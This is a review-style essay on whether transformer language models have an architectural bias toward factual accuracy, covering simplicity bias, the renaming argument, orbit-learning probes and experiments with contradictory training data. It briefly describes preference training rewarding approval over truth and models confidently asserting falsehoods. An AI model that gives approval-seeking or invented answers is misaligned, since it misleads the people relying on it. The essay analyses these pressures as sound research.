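# Does language model architecture favour factual accuracy? Separating the effects of architecture, training objective, data and fine-tuning

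## What an architectural bias toward accuracy would be

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the beginning of a passage, it calculates how likely each possible next word is. Software then picks a word, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation. Assistants such as ChatGPT produce their answers this way. They get many facts right, but they also produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that their source does not support. Most of these systems use the same network design, the transformer, and researchers disagree about whether it helps accuracy, harms it or makes no difference.

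The disagreement is hard to settle by looking at finished systems, because their accuracy depends on at least four things: the architecture, the training objective, the training data, and the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### How a language model works

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates the calculation with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the". Software first splits the phrase into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token and its position. A stack of layers then updates these lists, with each layer recalculating every token's list from its current values and the lists of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the list for the final "the" to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A good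 model assigns much of the probability to "Angels", Trout's baseball team.

A transformer layer first uses attention to move information between positions, then uses a feed-forward layer to process each position separately. The feed-forward layer holds much of the stored factual knowledge. For attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value from each token's embedding, all of them lists of numbers. It compares a token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, and the better the match, the more of the matching token's value it mixes into the result. This can bring information about "Trout" to the position where the network has to name a team. Attention is one kind of context mixer, the part of a network that combines information from different positions. State-space models such as Mamba use another kind, which carries the earlier text forward in a summary of fixed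 size.

A model's architecture is its plan of layers and connections. It contains no facts. Those enter through the weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside the layers. The weights usually start at random values.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the weights. The network reads passages from a vast body of text, assigns probabilities at every position, and pays a penalty that depends on the token that actually came next. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, … the penalty, or cross-entropy loss, is

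L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If "Angels" comes next and the network gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01, the loss would be 4.6. Training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the sum of these losses. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) points out that every term in the sum rewards agreement with the text, regardless of whether the text is true. When a web page names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the loss rises if the network shifts probability from "Sydney" to "Canberra".

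Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. Instruction tuning trains the model further on example requests with suitable answers, and preference training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer that people or automated judges favour. Sadi and colleagues therefore apply the point that the objective has no term for truth only to pretraining, though they add that preference training rewards predicted approval, which is not the same as truth.

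### Inductive bias

Suppose a learner is given a single example, in which the input is 2 and the output is 4. "Add two" and "double it" both fit. For the input 5, the first rule gives 7 and the second gives 10, and the data doesn't determine which is right. Whatever makes the learner settle on one rule is its inductive bias. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) notes that any finite training set fits several generalisations. A learner without any bias could only repeat its examples. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses linear regression as the simplest case of inductive bias, because the method assumes a linear relationship before it is given any data.

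Neural networks differ in how they resolve such ties. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) tested several designs on toy tasks. In one task, the examples fitted both a hierarchical rule, which depends on how symbols nest inside one another, and a linear rule, which depends only on their order. Convolutional networks, which read a sequence through a sliding window, agreed perfectly with the linear rule, while Transformers above a small size agreed perfectly with the hierarchical one. Only the design differed, so the preference came from the architecture. The data also mattered. In a version of the add-or-double problem that used strings of symbols instead of numbers, most of the networks approximated the adding rule when the training example had a medium length, but a considerable fraction switched to doubling when it was longer.

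An architectural bias toward accuracy would be a bias of this sort that favours true answers when the training text favours neither true nor false ones. If the text answered a question correctly and incorrectly equally often, and in the same style, a model with this bias would "prefer" the correct answer, meaning only that it would assign that answer a higher probability. It would do so consistently across subjects.

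### Factuality and faithfulness

Accuracy needs to be divided into factuality and faithfulness. An output is factual if it agrees with the world, and faithful if it agrees with the text or instructions the model received, whether or not these are true. The two usually coincide, because most documents that people give a model are roughly right.

Faithfulness to a document and factual accuracy conflict when the document is wrong. Sadi and colleagues gave models short texts containing a planted falsehood, such as that the capital of Australia is Sydney, after worked examples that asked for answers from the text alone. The faithful answer is then "Sydney", even though the true answer is "Canberra". A network that copies reliably from its input is therefore useful for summarising contracts but offers poor protection against a bad source. Questions with no accompanying text, which test free recall,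 avoid this conflict because the model has to answer from its weights.

### What "favours accuracy" can mean

The sentence "transformers favour accurate answers" hides several claims, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

Read strictly, the sentence means that the architecture favours true statements because they are true. That would be surprising, because the network's only input is text. True sentences would need to share some feature in the text that false sentences lack and that this architecture picks up.

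A more modest reading is that the design stores facts well and retrieves them when a question calls for them. This requires no preference for truth. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist quoted by Levinstein and Herrmann, allows that a language model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. An encyclopedia stores mistakes as securely as facts. A network with more room for facts should answer more questions correctly after training on accurate text, but it should also reproduce more errors after training on inaccurate text. A high quiz score is therefore evidence about the network's storage and its training text together.

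The remaining possibility is that the architecture favours some other property that true statements often have, most obviously frequency, but perhaps simplicity or internal consistency. Fisher (2024), a philosopher, observes that "The capital of France is Paris" will have appeared far more often in the training text than the same sentence with "Berlin", so the most likely word is also the correct one. To test for this kind of preference, an experimenter has to give the false answers the property in question. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, did this with mathematical problems that appeared in the training text once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In the main experiments, the largest of four small transformers favoured the correct solutions when the errors were random, but none of the four did when the errors all followed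 one consistent false rule, although a preference for truth itself should have had the same effect in both cases.

### Who expects what

The hopeful view rests on a link between prediction and compression. Arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a file compressor by using about −log₂ p bits for a token with predicted probability p. "Angels" takes one bit at a probability of 0.5 and 6.6 bits at 0.01, which is the cross-entropy loss in different units. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) argues that a compressor can also be turned into a predictor, at least for compression schemes it calls monotone. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, goes much further. He has argued that text is a projection of the world, so a network that predicts text well enough must recover the reality behind it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) retells his example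 of a detective story, in which predicting the culprit's name requires some grasp of the facts, lies and motives in the plot.

Levinstein and Herrmann defend a more cautious version. An investor who cares only about profit may still form beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. Similarly, tracking the truth might help a network predict tokens. They conclude that whether it does is largely an empirical question.

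Compression may not be enough to lead a model to the truth. Queloz and Beckmann contrast Kepler, who reduced two decades of planetary observations to three laws, with a stenographer who rewrites the same observations in shorthand. Both compress the observations, but only Kepler improves anyone's understanding of the planets. Language models also compress what people wrote. According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), they imitate the human model of the world found in text, not the world itself. That human model presumably includes widely shared mistakes. The argument that compression leads to truth applies to any network that minimises this loss, with or without attention, so it is a claim about the training objective.

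On the second view, truth plays no part in the process. The best-known statement of this view is "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), in which Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Fisher broadly accepts the comparison but thinks that suitable guardrails, such as a check on outputs before they reach the user, could stop a model from bullshitting. The second view is compatible with high accuracy, since frequent sentences are often true. Levinstein and Herrmann object to a related inference, which they find in Shanahan and in the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, that a model's internal workings must be insensitive to truth because it outputs probabilities for words.

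On the pessimistic view, the design of language models works against truth. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, describe transformers as "coherence engines" and trace hallucination to four mechanisms. The model must always produce another token, attention makes each token fit the rest of the passage, the loss rewards resemblance to human text, and fine-tuning rewards complete answers over refusals. Only attention is part of the architecture in the sense used here. The others are a way of generating text, a training objective and a kind of post-training, and engineers can change each of them without changing the network's layers.

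*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), by the same authors, calls hallucination an "architectural inevitability" and disputes the view of OpenAI researchers who blame evaluations that reward guessing. Its evidence is an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured set of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. The paper reports that this prevented every false answer. The result is a good argument for external checks but little evidence about the cause of the errors, because the experiment leaves the transformer unchanged and never tries the same task with a different network. The argument that a transformer cannot decline to answer is also weaker than it looks, because "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, and the paper concedes that a model can learn to produce it as a pattern.

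### Changing one factor at a time

It would help to run an experiment that changes one factor, holds the others fixed and checks whether accuracy changes. Research on grammar shows how much can go wrong without one. English speakers turn "The dog can bark" into "Can the dog bark?". A learner could infer that the first auxiliary verb moves to the front (a linear rule) or that the main clause's auxiliary does (a hierarchical rule), and the two rules give different results only for sentences such as "The dog that can bark will sleep". *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) argued that models trained on vast datasets reveal little about the architecture's own bias, since the data may already have taught the right rule. It instead used data that fit both rules, and the transformers favoured the linear one, unlike those in the toy task above. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) compared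 five training objectives and found that only language modelling consistently gave strong hierarchical generalisation. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) traced the choice of rule to characteristics of the training data. The transformer's apparent bias therefore depended on its training objective and data.

The same logic carries over to factual accuracy:

| Factor | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
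|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The context mixer | Training text, tokenizer, approximate size, loss | The Pythia (attention) and Mamba (state-space) models that Sadi and colleagues compare |
| Training objective | The loss | Network design, training text | The five objectives in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* |
| Data | The kind or number of errors in the text | Network design, loss | The random and consistent errors in Krestnikov's experiments |
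| Post-training | Instruction tuning or preference training | The base model | One model before and after tuning |
| No single factor | All of the above, plus tools and hidden instructions | Nothing that outsiders can verify | Two commercial assistants |

Real experiments don't separate these factors as cleanly as the table does. The Pythia and Mamba models, for example, differ in some details besides the mixer. Post-training changes the data and the objective together, so comparing a model before and after it measures the effect of the whole stage. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) notes that a single architecture can also show very different biases depending on its initial weights. An effect found with the other factors held at one setting may shrink or vanish at another.

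Comparing commercial assistants does not isolate the effect of architecture. If one company's model answers more questions correctly than another's, the reason could be cleaner training text, a larger network, different fine-tuning or access to a search engine, and companies publish too little for an outsider to tell. A single product can also change while keeping the same name. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed account of how John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond in front of photographers. In November it replied to the same prompt that no such incident was on record. Fisher's impression was that ChatGPT had begun to check its possible outputs for truth, but new fine-tuning or the randomness in how the software picks each word could also explain the change.

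## What transformers favour before they see any data

If an architecture has a bias of its own, some of it should show before training. Researchers test for this by assigning random weights to a large sample of networks with the same design and recording which kinds of function they compute often and which they almost never compute. An untrained network can only have a bias toward some kinds of pattern, and researchers have mostly studied whether that bias is toward simple ones.

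### Measuring simplicity

Much of this work measures simplicity by sensitivity, which applies to functions that take a string of zeros and ones and return one of two answers. The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is the number of single-bit changes to x that change the answer. The average sensitivity is the mean over all 2ⁿ inputs of length n:

s(f) = (1/2ⁿ) Σₓ (number of bits of x whose change alters f(x))

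Four functions of three bits show the range:

| Function | Answer | Bits whose change alters the answer | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Whether the number of ones is even | All three, for every input | 3 |
| Majority | Whether ones outnumber zeros | None for 000 and 111, two for each of the other six inputs | 1.5 |
| Copy the first bit | The first bit | One, for every input | 1 |
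| Constant | Always the same | None | 0 |

The average sensitivity of majority is (2 × 0 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.5. If a coin toss decided the answer for every input, about half of all single-bit changes would alter the answer, so the average sensitivity would be about n/2. Researchers often divide by n to compare strings of different lengths, which gives about 0.5 for coin-toss functions and 1 for parity.

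Parity turns up in ordinary language. "It is false that it is false that Paris is in France" is true because Paris is in France and the number of negations is even. An architecture that disfavours sensitive functions should have difficulty with long chains of negations, regardless of how it handles facts such as capitals and dates.

### What random transformers compute

In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared random transformers with random LSTMs, an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a summary forward. They drew the weights in four ways, sampled between 75 and 1,000 networks for each configuration, and measured the sensitivity of the functions the networks computed, mostly on strings of 20 bits. When the weights were spread evenly between −10 and 10, or drawn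 from a similarly wide normal distribution, the transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity far more often than the LSTMs did. The other two methods produce much smaller weights, like those engineers use to start training, and with these both designs had low sensitivity, with the transformers only somewhat lower.

A bias in random networks matters only if it survives training, and there is an argument that it should. Suppose someone kept drawing random networks until one fit every training example. The chance of getting each function that fits would be proportional to how often random weights produce it, so the result would usually be a simple function, since those are the most common. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary training arrives at functions with roughly these probabilities. They also trained both designs on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random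 labels, so there was no rule to learn. Both learned increasingly sensitive functions as they fitted the labels, but the transformers ended at much lower sensitivity.

One of their experiments shows something close to a preference for correct answers. The correct label depended on only a few bits of the string, and the experimenters made 10% of the training labels wrong. The transformers still predicted the correct labels of new strings almost perfectly, whereas the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels too and did badly. A leaning toward simplicity separated correct labels from wrong ones here because the true rule was simple and the errors followed no rule.

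Hahn and Rofin (2024) explained the leaning mathematically in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* Attention computes a weighted average over positions, so changing a single bit in a string of n bits usually shifts the result by only about 1/n. Changing one bit always reverses the parity, so a network that computes parity has to turn that tiny shift into the opposite answer. It can do this through layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard spread. When the numbers are nearly equal, layer normalisation divides by something close to zero and magnifies small differences, but this also magnifies the effect of small changes to the weights.

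Their theorem makes this precise for transformers that are wide compared with their depth. Take a transformer that answers −1 or +1, shift its weights by a small amount in a random direction, and record the average squared change in its output. For long enough inputs, however small the shift, this change is at least roughly

s(f)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with the network's width)

For parity, s(f)/n equals 1 at every length, which is a large change when the two possible answers differ by only 2. The weights that compute parity therefore sit in a sharp minimum, where even a tiny change to them raises the loss substantially. For majority, s(f) grows only with the square root of n, so s(f)/n falls toward zero and the theorem allows a wide minimum. Transformers can represent parity for long strings, but training seldom finds the weights. Hahn and Rofin note that this obstacle disappears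 if the model can write intermediate results on a scratchpad.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the space of possible weights each function occupies. It proves that, with probability 1, a transformer with random weights will have inputs at which changing any single bit leaves the answer the same, once the strings are long enough. For strings of length N, there are at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such inputs, where D is the network's width and L its number of layers. Parity has no such inputs, because changing any bit changes its answer. The weights that compute parity at all lengths therefore form a set of measure zero, and a random draw will almost surely miss it. A function whose outputs are set by coin tosses has at least one such input with a probability of only about 0.63, so the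 abundance of simple functions does not explain the result.

The theorem's measure-zero result also applies to "copy the first bit", because changing that bit always changes the output. Yet Kövér and colleagues confirmed in their own experiments that transformers reliably learn this function at moderate lengths. The result concerns what happens as strings grow without limit, so it doesn't predict failure at any particular length. The proof also assumes that the network must answer with a fixed margin of confidence, and it removes the small constant that normally stops layer normalisation from dividing by zero. With that constant in place, transformers can recognise only constant functions on arbitrarily long strings. For majority, which transformers learn well, the paper only conjectures that the right weights have positive volume.

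### Which parts of the network are responsible

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) traced the preference to particular building blocks. They gave small networks random weights, evaluated them on a grid of two-dimensional inputs and displayed the outputs as greyscale images. A simple function looks like a smooth gradient and a complex one like static. They measured complexity in three ways, including how well a standard compression algorithm shrank the outputs.

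Several common components pushed the functions toward simplicity: ReLUs (which replace negative numbers with zero), residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation. Depth and large weights pushed toward complexity, though networks with ReLUs stayed simple regardless of either. Width made no difference. Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention does, also raised complexity. The experiments tested multiplication in simple networks without attention, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that attention, the transformer's most distinctive component, is not the source of its simplicity. Random transformers did produce sequences of low complexity, and the level of complexity varied with their components.

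Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any level of complexity. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise, and it was practically useless after training. Some preference for simplicity therefore seems necessary for learning, but the components that produce it are common to many architectures.

### From simple to true

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the best reason to expect a link between simplicity and truth. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. "01" repeated a thousand times has a very short program, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and at most 1 in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. A "no free lunch" theorem states that all learners do equally well on unseen cases when averaged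 over every possible problem. Goldblum and colleagues reply that nearly all of those problems are incompressible noise, while the data people collect about the world compress well. A learner that favours short descriptions should therefore predict unseen cases correctly more often than one that doesn't.

The experimenters also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. Convolutional networks designed for images learned to classify rows of tables, including data on airline delays, after the experimenters had laid the entries out as pixels. GPT-3 assigned probabilities to number sequences generated by simple formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability fell exponentially as the formula grew longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Training could have caused this preference, so the experimenters also generated sequences with GPT-2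 models that had random weights. These models also produced repetitive sequences exponentially more often than complex ones, and pretraining strengthened the tendency.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh and colleagues, connects simplicity to reality more directly. It argues that networks come to represent data in similar ways as they improve, even when one handles images and another text, because they are converging on a statistical model of the reality that generates the data. Such a model would be useful for many tasks, and it might be relatively simple if scientists are right that the fundamental laws of nature are simple. A learner that favours simplicity would then tend to learn it.

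Even if the hypothesis is right, it gives little reason to credit the transformer, because networks with different architectures and training objectives also converge. This suggests that the cause is something they share, such as the world their data comes from. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

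A more basic difficulty is that "simple" has been used to mean both having a short description and having low sensitivity. A program for parity takes one line, so parity has very low Kolmogorov complexity, but it also has the highest possible sensitivity, and transformers avoid it. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that functions of low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity, but the reverse doesn't always hold. The argument from compressible data therefore supports a preference for short descriptions, which is somewhat different from a transformer's preference for low sensitivity. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that a transformer performs a bounded amount of computation on each input, which rules out many short algorithms that would generalise well.

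A short description can also be false. "The capital is the largest city" is shorter than a list of capitals and correct for France and Japan, but it wrongly gives Sydney for Australia. A learner that favoured the simplest rule fitting the countries it knew would therefore get Australia wrong if it had not seen the right answer.

### The renaming argument

A symmetry at the start of training shows more exactly what information the architecture lacks. If "Paris" and "Tokyo" are single tokens in a body of text, swapping them throughout produces a second version in which Tokyo is the capital of France and the Eiffel Tower stands in Tokyo. If transformers had a built-in bias towards truth, they should learn this second version less readily.

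The network receives only the embedding of each token, not its spelling. At the start of training, software fills all the embeddings with random numbers from the same distribution. Bhattamishra and colleagues, for instance, used a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the default in a popular software library. Let θ be one complete set of starting weights, and let θ′ be the same set with the numbers for "Paris" and "Tokyo" swapped, both in the embeddings and in the final step that gives each token its probability.

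Now run the first network on an original passage x and the second on its swapped version x′. The two perform the same arithmetic on the same numbers, so

P_θ′(x′) = P_θ(x)

Their losses are equal too, so training makes the same adjustments to both, except that the numbers for "Paris" in one network change as the numbers for "Tokyo" do in the other. If the networks receive their passages in the same order, then after every training step they still differ only by the exchange. If the first network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", the second gives "Tokyo" 0.9 at the same step.

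The initial weights for both tokens are drawn from the same distribution, so θ and θ′ are equally likely starting points. Every possible training run on the original text therefore has an equally likely counterpart on the swapped text that learns just as fast and as well. The architecture and the random initial weights contain no information about which name fits which city. The same proof works for any other swap of tokens, including "true" and "false".

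A fair objection to the renaming argument is that the swapped text contains no falsehoods. If every document uses "Tokyo" for the city on the Seine, "Tokyo" has become that city's name. Real errors are local, as when one web page gives Tokyo as the capital of France but thousands of other documents place the French parliament and the president's residence in Paris. The error breaks a pattern that the rest of the text supports, so a network has to store it as an exception. A preference for simplicity could work against such exceptions. The renaming argument does not address this possibility, because the swap preserves every pattern.

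This reply supports a weaker claim than a preference for truth. The surrounding documents penalise an error only when it conflicts with them, and this favours accuracy only if most of them are accurate. An error that comes with a consistent set of supporting errors avoids the penalty. This account would predict Krestnikov's result, in which models lost their preference for correct solutions when the wrong ones followed a single rule.

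Many facts follow no pattern, so a network's preference for simplicity does not favour the true version over a false one. A register of 1,000 people's birthdays (without the years) takes about 8,500 bits to write down, since each date is one of 365 possibilities and log₂ 365 is about 8.5. Shuffling the dates among the people makes the register false, but it still takes the same number of bits. A date may be tied to a few other statements, such as a person's age when some event took place, but most of these arbitrary facts have almost no connection to others. A model can therefore get them right only if its training text states them correctly.

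### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Physics should suit the hopeful view much better than birthdays do, because the data follow a short law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated planetary orbits. The training set had 20 billion tokens in 10 million sequences, each from a different solar system. Each sequence listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, so that the model predicted positions as a language model predicts words. On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, above 0.9999.

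The experimenters devised an inductive bias probe to test whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics during training. The probe infers a learner's assumptions from how it extrapolates from a little data. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they move next. The experimenters made 100 small datasets whose answers depended only on these quantities, trained the model further on each one, and compared its extrapolations with those of an "oracle" that received the quantities directly. The model often gave similar answers for very different physical situations and different answers for similar ones.

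A second test measured how well the model could predict gravitational forces. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. After further training on examples of the true forces, the model still predicted them poorly. The experimenters then used software that searches for a formula matching a set of numbers. Given the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems, the software found five different laws, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and did not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

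Vafa and colleagues also compared architectures on two simpler problems, and transformers had no general advantage. In the first, a walker moves along a line of five positions, and the test checks whether a model gives the same answer when different routes lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48, Mamba 0.57 and an LSTM 0.78. On the board game Othello, the transformer scored highest by this measure, at 0.70, but it was worse than Mamba at telling different boards apart. All the models tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves, since predicting the next move had never required telling them apart.

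Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the problem lay in the set-up, not in transformers in general. Part of their diagnosis is that, as in the renaming argument, each of the 7,000 bins starts with an unrelated random embedding, so neighbouring positions initially have no more in common than distant ones. They found that the embeddings in the trained model from Vafa's team had recovered only an approximate map of space (an R² of about 0.86). They therefore gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its inputs during training to stop small errors from building up.

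That removed the blurred map but did not produce Newton's law. With a context of 100 past positions, the transformer's internal values encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, which amounts to Kepler's description of an orbit. They encoded the forces less precisely, with an R² of about 0.9. The R² for the forces rose to about 0.999 only when the experimenters cut the context to the last two positions.

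The reply shows that a design choice can determine which regularity a network learns, but not that the standard design favours the deeper one. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they already knew that two successive positions determine the next in Newtonian mechanics. The long-context version predicted orbits more accurately, so someone selecting models by their predictions would have discarded the Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues also used simpler data and looked for forces in the network's internal values, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested how the model extrapolated to new tasks.

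### Where the preference for simplicity does harm

A bias towards simple functions can help on average but hurt on a particular problem. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems by letting an algorithm redesign the activation function, usually a ReLU, to suit each dataset. For recognising objects or digits in images, the algorithm produced activation functions much like those already in use. But when the task was to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten categories, using the same images, networks with redesigned activation functions beat those with ReLUs by computing more complex functions.

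Ordinary networks also generally did worse on 16 datasets of tables than decision trees, an older method that splits the data by a series of yes-or-no questions. New activation functions closed the gap. In a table, a small change to one entry, such as the day of the week, may change the correct answer abruptly, and a network that favours smooth functions is slow to learn this. The study also covered shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy feature that happens to go with the right answer in the training data. Changing the activation function could change which features the network relied on.

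Those experiments used image classifiers and other small networks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, applied a similar method to a GPT-2-type transformer, adjusting the curves in its attention and feed-forward layers. They then kept the new curves fixed and trained the model from scratch. It learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster than the standard transformer. The benefits rarely carried over between tasks unless the tasks were closely related, such as addition with the digits in normal and in reversed order. Many of the specialised designs did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they were not designed for.

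For English text and computer code, the gains were small but consistent, and they transferred much better between datasets. The standard transformer seems to suit natural language fairly well and arithmetic badly, even though "1009 + 1092 = 2101" is true by a short and completely reliable rule. The standard design learns that rule more slowly than a slightly altered design does.

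## Which answer wins when the training text contradicts itself

A preference for simple patterns could still help a model favour true answers if errors are usually harder to describe than the truth. Krestnikov tested this by training small transformers on text containing both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. The first version of his preprint, from March 2026, reported striking results, but he has since revised it heavily, mainly because the original measure could show a preference where none existed. In the latest version, the preference for correct answers is modest, and he does not claim it for models with fewer than 86 million parameters.

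### The compression argument

The argument comes from the minimum description length principle, which ranks explanations of some data by how briefly they allow someone to write the data down. Imagine sending a collection of worked problems to a person who must reconstruct it exactly. The sender can first transmit a model M, such as a set of rules, and then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the data D with the model's help. The length of this two-part code is

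L(M) + L(D | M)

A rule that accounts for a lot of data saves more bits than it takes to state. Suppose there are 5,000 problems, and the rules for solving them correctly take 2,000 bits. The correct solutions follow from those rules, so encoding them takes no more bits. If each wrong solution contains one of 16 equally likely slips, no rule predicts which slip occurs, so each wrong solution needs log₂ 16 = 4 bits to specify its slip, or 20,000 bits for all 5,000. But if the wrong solutions all follow one false rule, that rule only has to be stated once, and the whole set may take no more bits than the correct solutions do.

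In intermediate cases, each problem uses one of N false rules, chosen at random. The sender then also has to state which rule was chosen, which takes log₂ N bits per problem. Over 5,000 problems, this would add 5,000 bits for two rules and about 16,600 for ten.

Krestnikov hypothesises that a language model trained on text that contradicts itself will favour whichever set of answers has the shorter description, whether or not it is true. Correct solutions should then have an advantage over random errors, but not over errors that follow a single consistent rule.

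The two-part code describes training only in part, because cross-entropy loss corresponds only to the second part, L(D | M), and has no term for the length of the model. Any pressure toward a short model must come from elsewhere, such as the network's design, its limited size or the way training adjusts the weights.

The loss by itself slightly penalises a model for favouring the correct answer beyond its frequency in the text. Suppose half the solutions to a problem are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, for an average loss of 2.66 bits. If it raised the correct answer to 0.59 and lowered each wrong one to 0.041, its loss would rise to 2.68 bits. Krestnikov now presents the description-length argument as motivation, based on an idealised learner,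 and doesn't claim to have proved anything about neural networks.

### Two solutions to every problem

The main training text contained 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. A program wrote out the solutions step by step in English, and algebra software verified them. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Both solutions had the same format, so neither frequency nor style indicated which was correct.

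Krestnikov used two kinds of wrong solutions in separate training runs. For random errors, the program inserted a plausible slip at a random step. For coherent errors, it applied one false rule to every problem of a given type. For example, the derivative of x³ is 3x², but a false rule that always dropped the coefficient would give x². The same rule would give x⁴ as the derivative of x⁵, so a network could learn the rule and predict the next mistake. Random slips might give 7x² for the first derivative and 5x³ for the second, and knowing one would not help predict the other.

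The models had 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters and a design much like GPT-2's. Even the largest was smaller than the smallest GPT-2 model OpenAI released. Models of every size processed the text one character at a time and trained for 5,000 steps. Each model started from random weights and trained only on this text, so it could not have learned elsewhere which solutions were right.

### How a pairwise test can create a preference

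The original test compared the probabilities a model assigned to a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem. Pair accuracy was the percentage of problems on which the correct solution had the higher probability. With random errors in the training text, it rose from 65% in the smallest model to 85% in the largest. With coherent errors, it stayed between 43% and 51%. If 50% means no preference, these figures show that transformers favour correct solutions over random errors, and that larger ones do so more strongly.

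A pair accuracy of 50% means no preference only when a problem has a single possible wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of ten wrong answers 5%. The correct answer is more likely than any one of the wrong answers, so pair accuracy is 100%. Yet the model has only reproduced the frequencies in its training text, where half of the solutions were correct.

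The corrected measure adds up the probability of every wrong answer that the program could have produced for the problem:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(wrong answerᵢ))

Its neutral value is the proportion of correct solutions in the training text, which is 50% in the main experiments. The next table shows both measures for hypothetical models that exactly match the frequencies in their training text and so have no bias towards correct or incorrect solutions.

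| Training text | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Pair accuracy | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half correct, one possible error | 50% | 50% | About 50%, since chance breaks the ties | 50% |
| Half correct, two possible errors | 50% | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Half correct, ten possible errors | 50% | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| One-tenth correct, thirty possible errors | 10% | 3% | 100% | 10% |

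Pair accuracy is therefore a fair measure for coherent errors, which give each problem only one wrong answer, but it is badly inflated for random errors.

### What remains after the correction

With random errors, the 86-million-parameter models gave correct answers 59.0% of the probability, 9 points above an even split. Their pair accuracy on the same text was 87.4%, 37 points above. Krestnikov finds a preference at this size on two bodies of text, so something seems to favour correct answers beyond their frequency, but much less than the early figures suggested.

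The smaller models showed no preference for correct answers on the main text. Pair accuracy was 53 points higher than the corrected share at 3.5 million parameters and 45 points higher at 26 million, which puts the shares at roughly 12% and 36%. These low shares don't mean that small models favour errors, because a poorly trained model gives a little probability to almost anything that looks like a solution, and the probabilities of the many wrong answers can add up to more than that of the single correct one. The corrected measure therefore has a downward bias of its own, which is worst for weak models and long lists of wrong answers.

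Krestnikov also had the models write out solutions to 500 new problems, with software choosing the most probable character at each step. Here even the smallest models did better after training with random errors, solving 30.5% of the problems, than after training with coherent ones, when they solved 20.8%. At 86 million parameters the figures were 52.8% and 35.6%. The gain in accuracy is real, but it does not require a preference either. If the errors divide their half of the probability among many answers, the correct answer is the most probable one, and choosing the most probable characters will tend to produce it. The models also had gaps in ability. After training with random errors, the largest solved 79.5% of the differentiation problems but none of the multi-step arithmetic.

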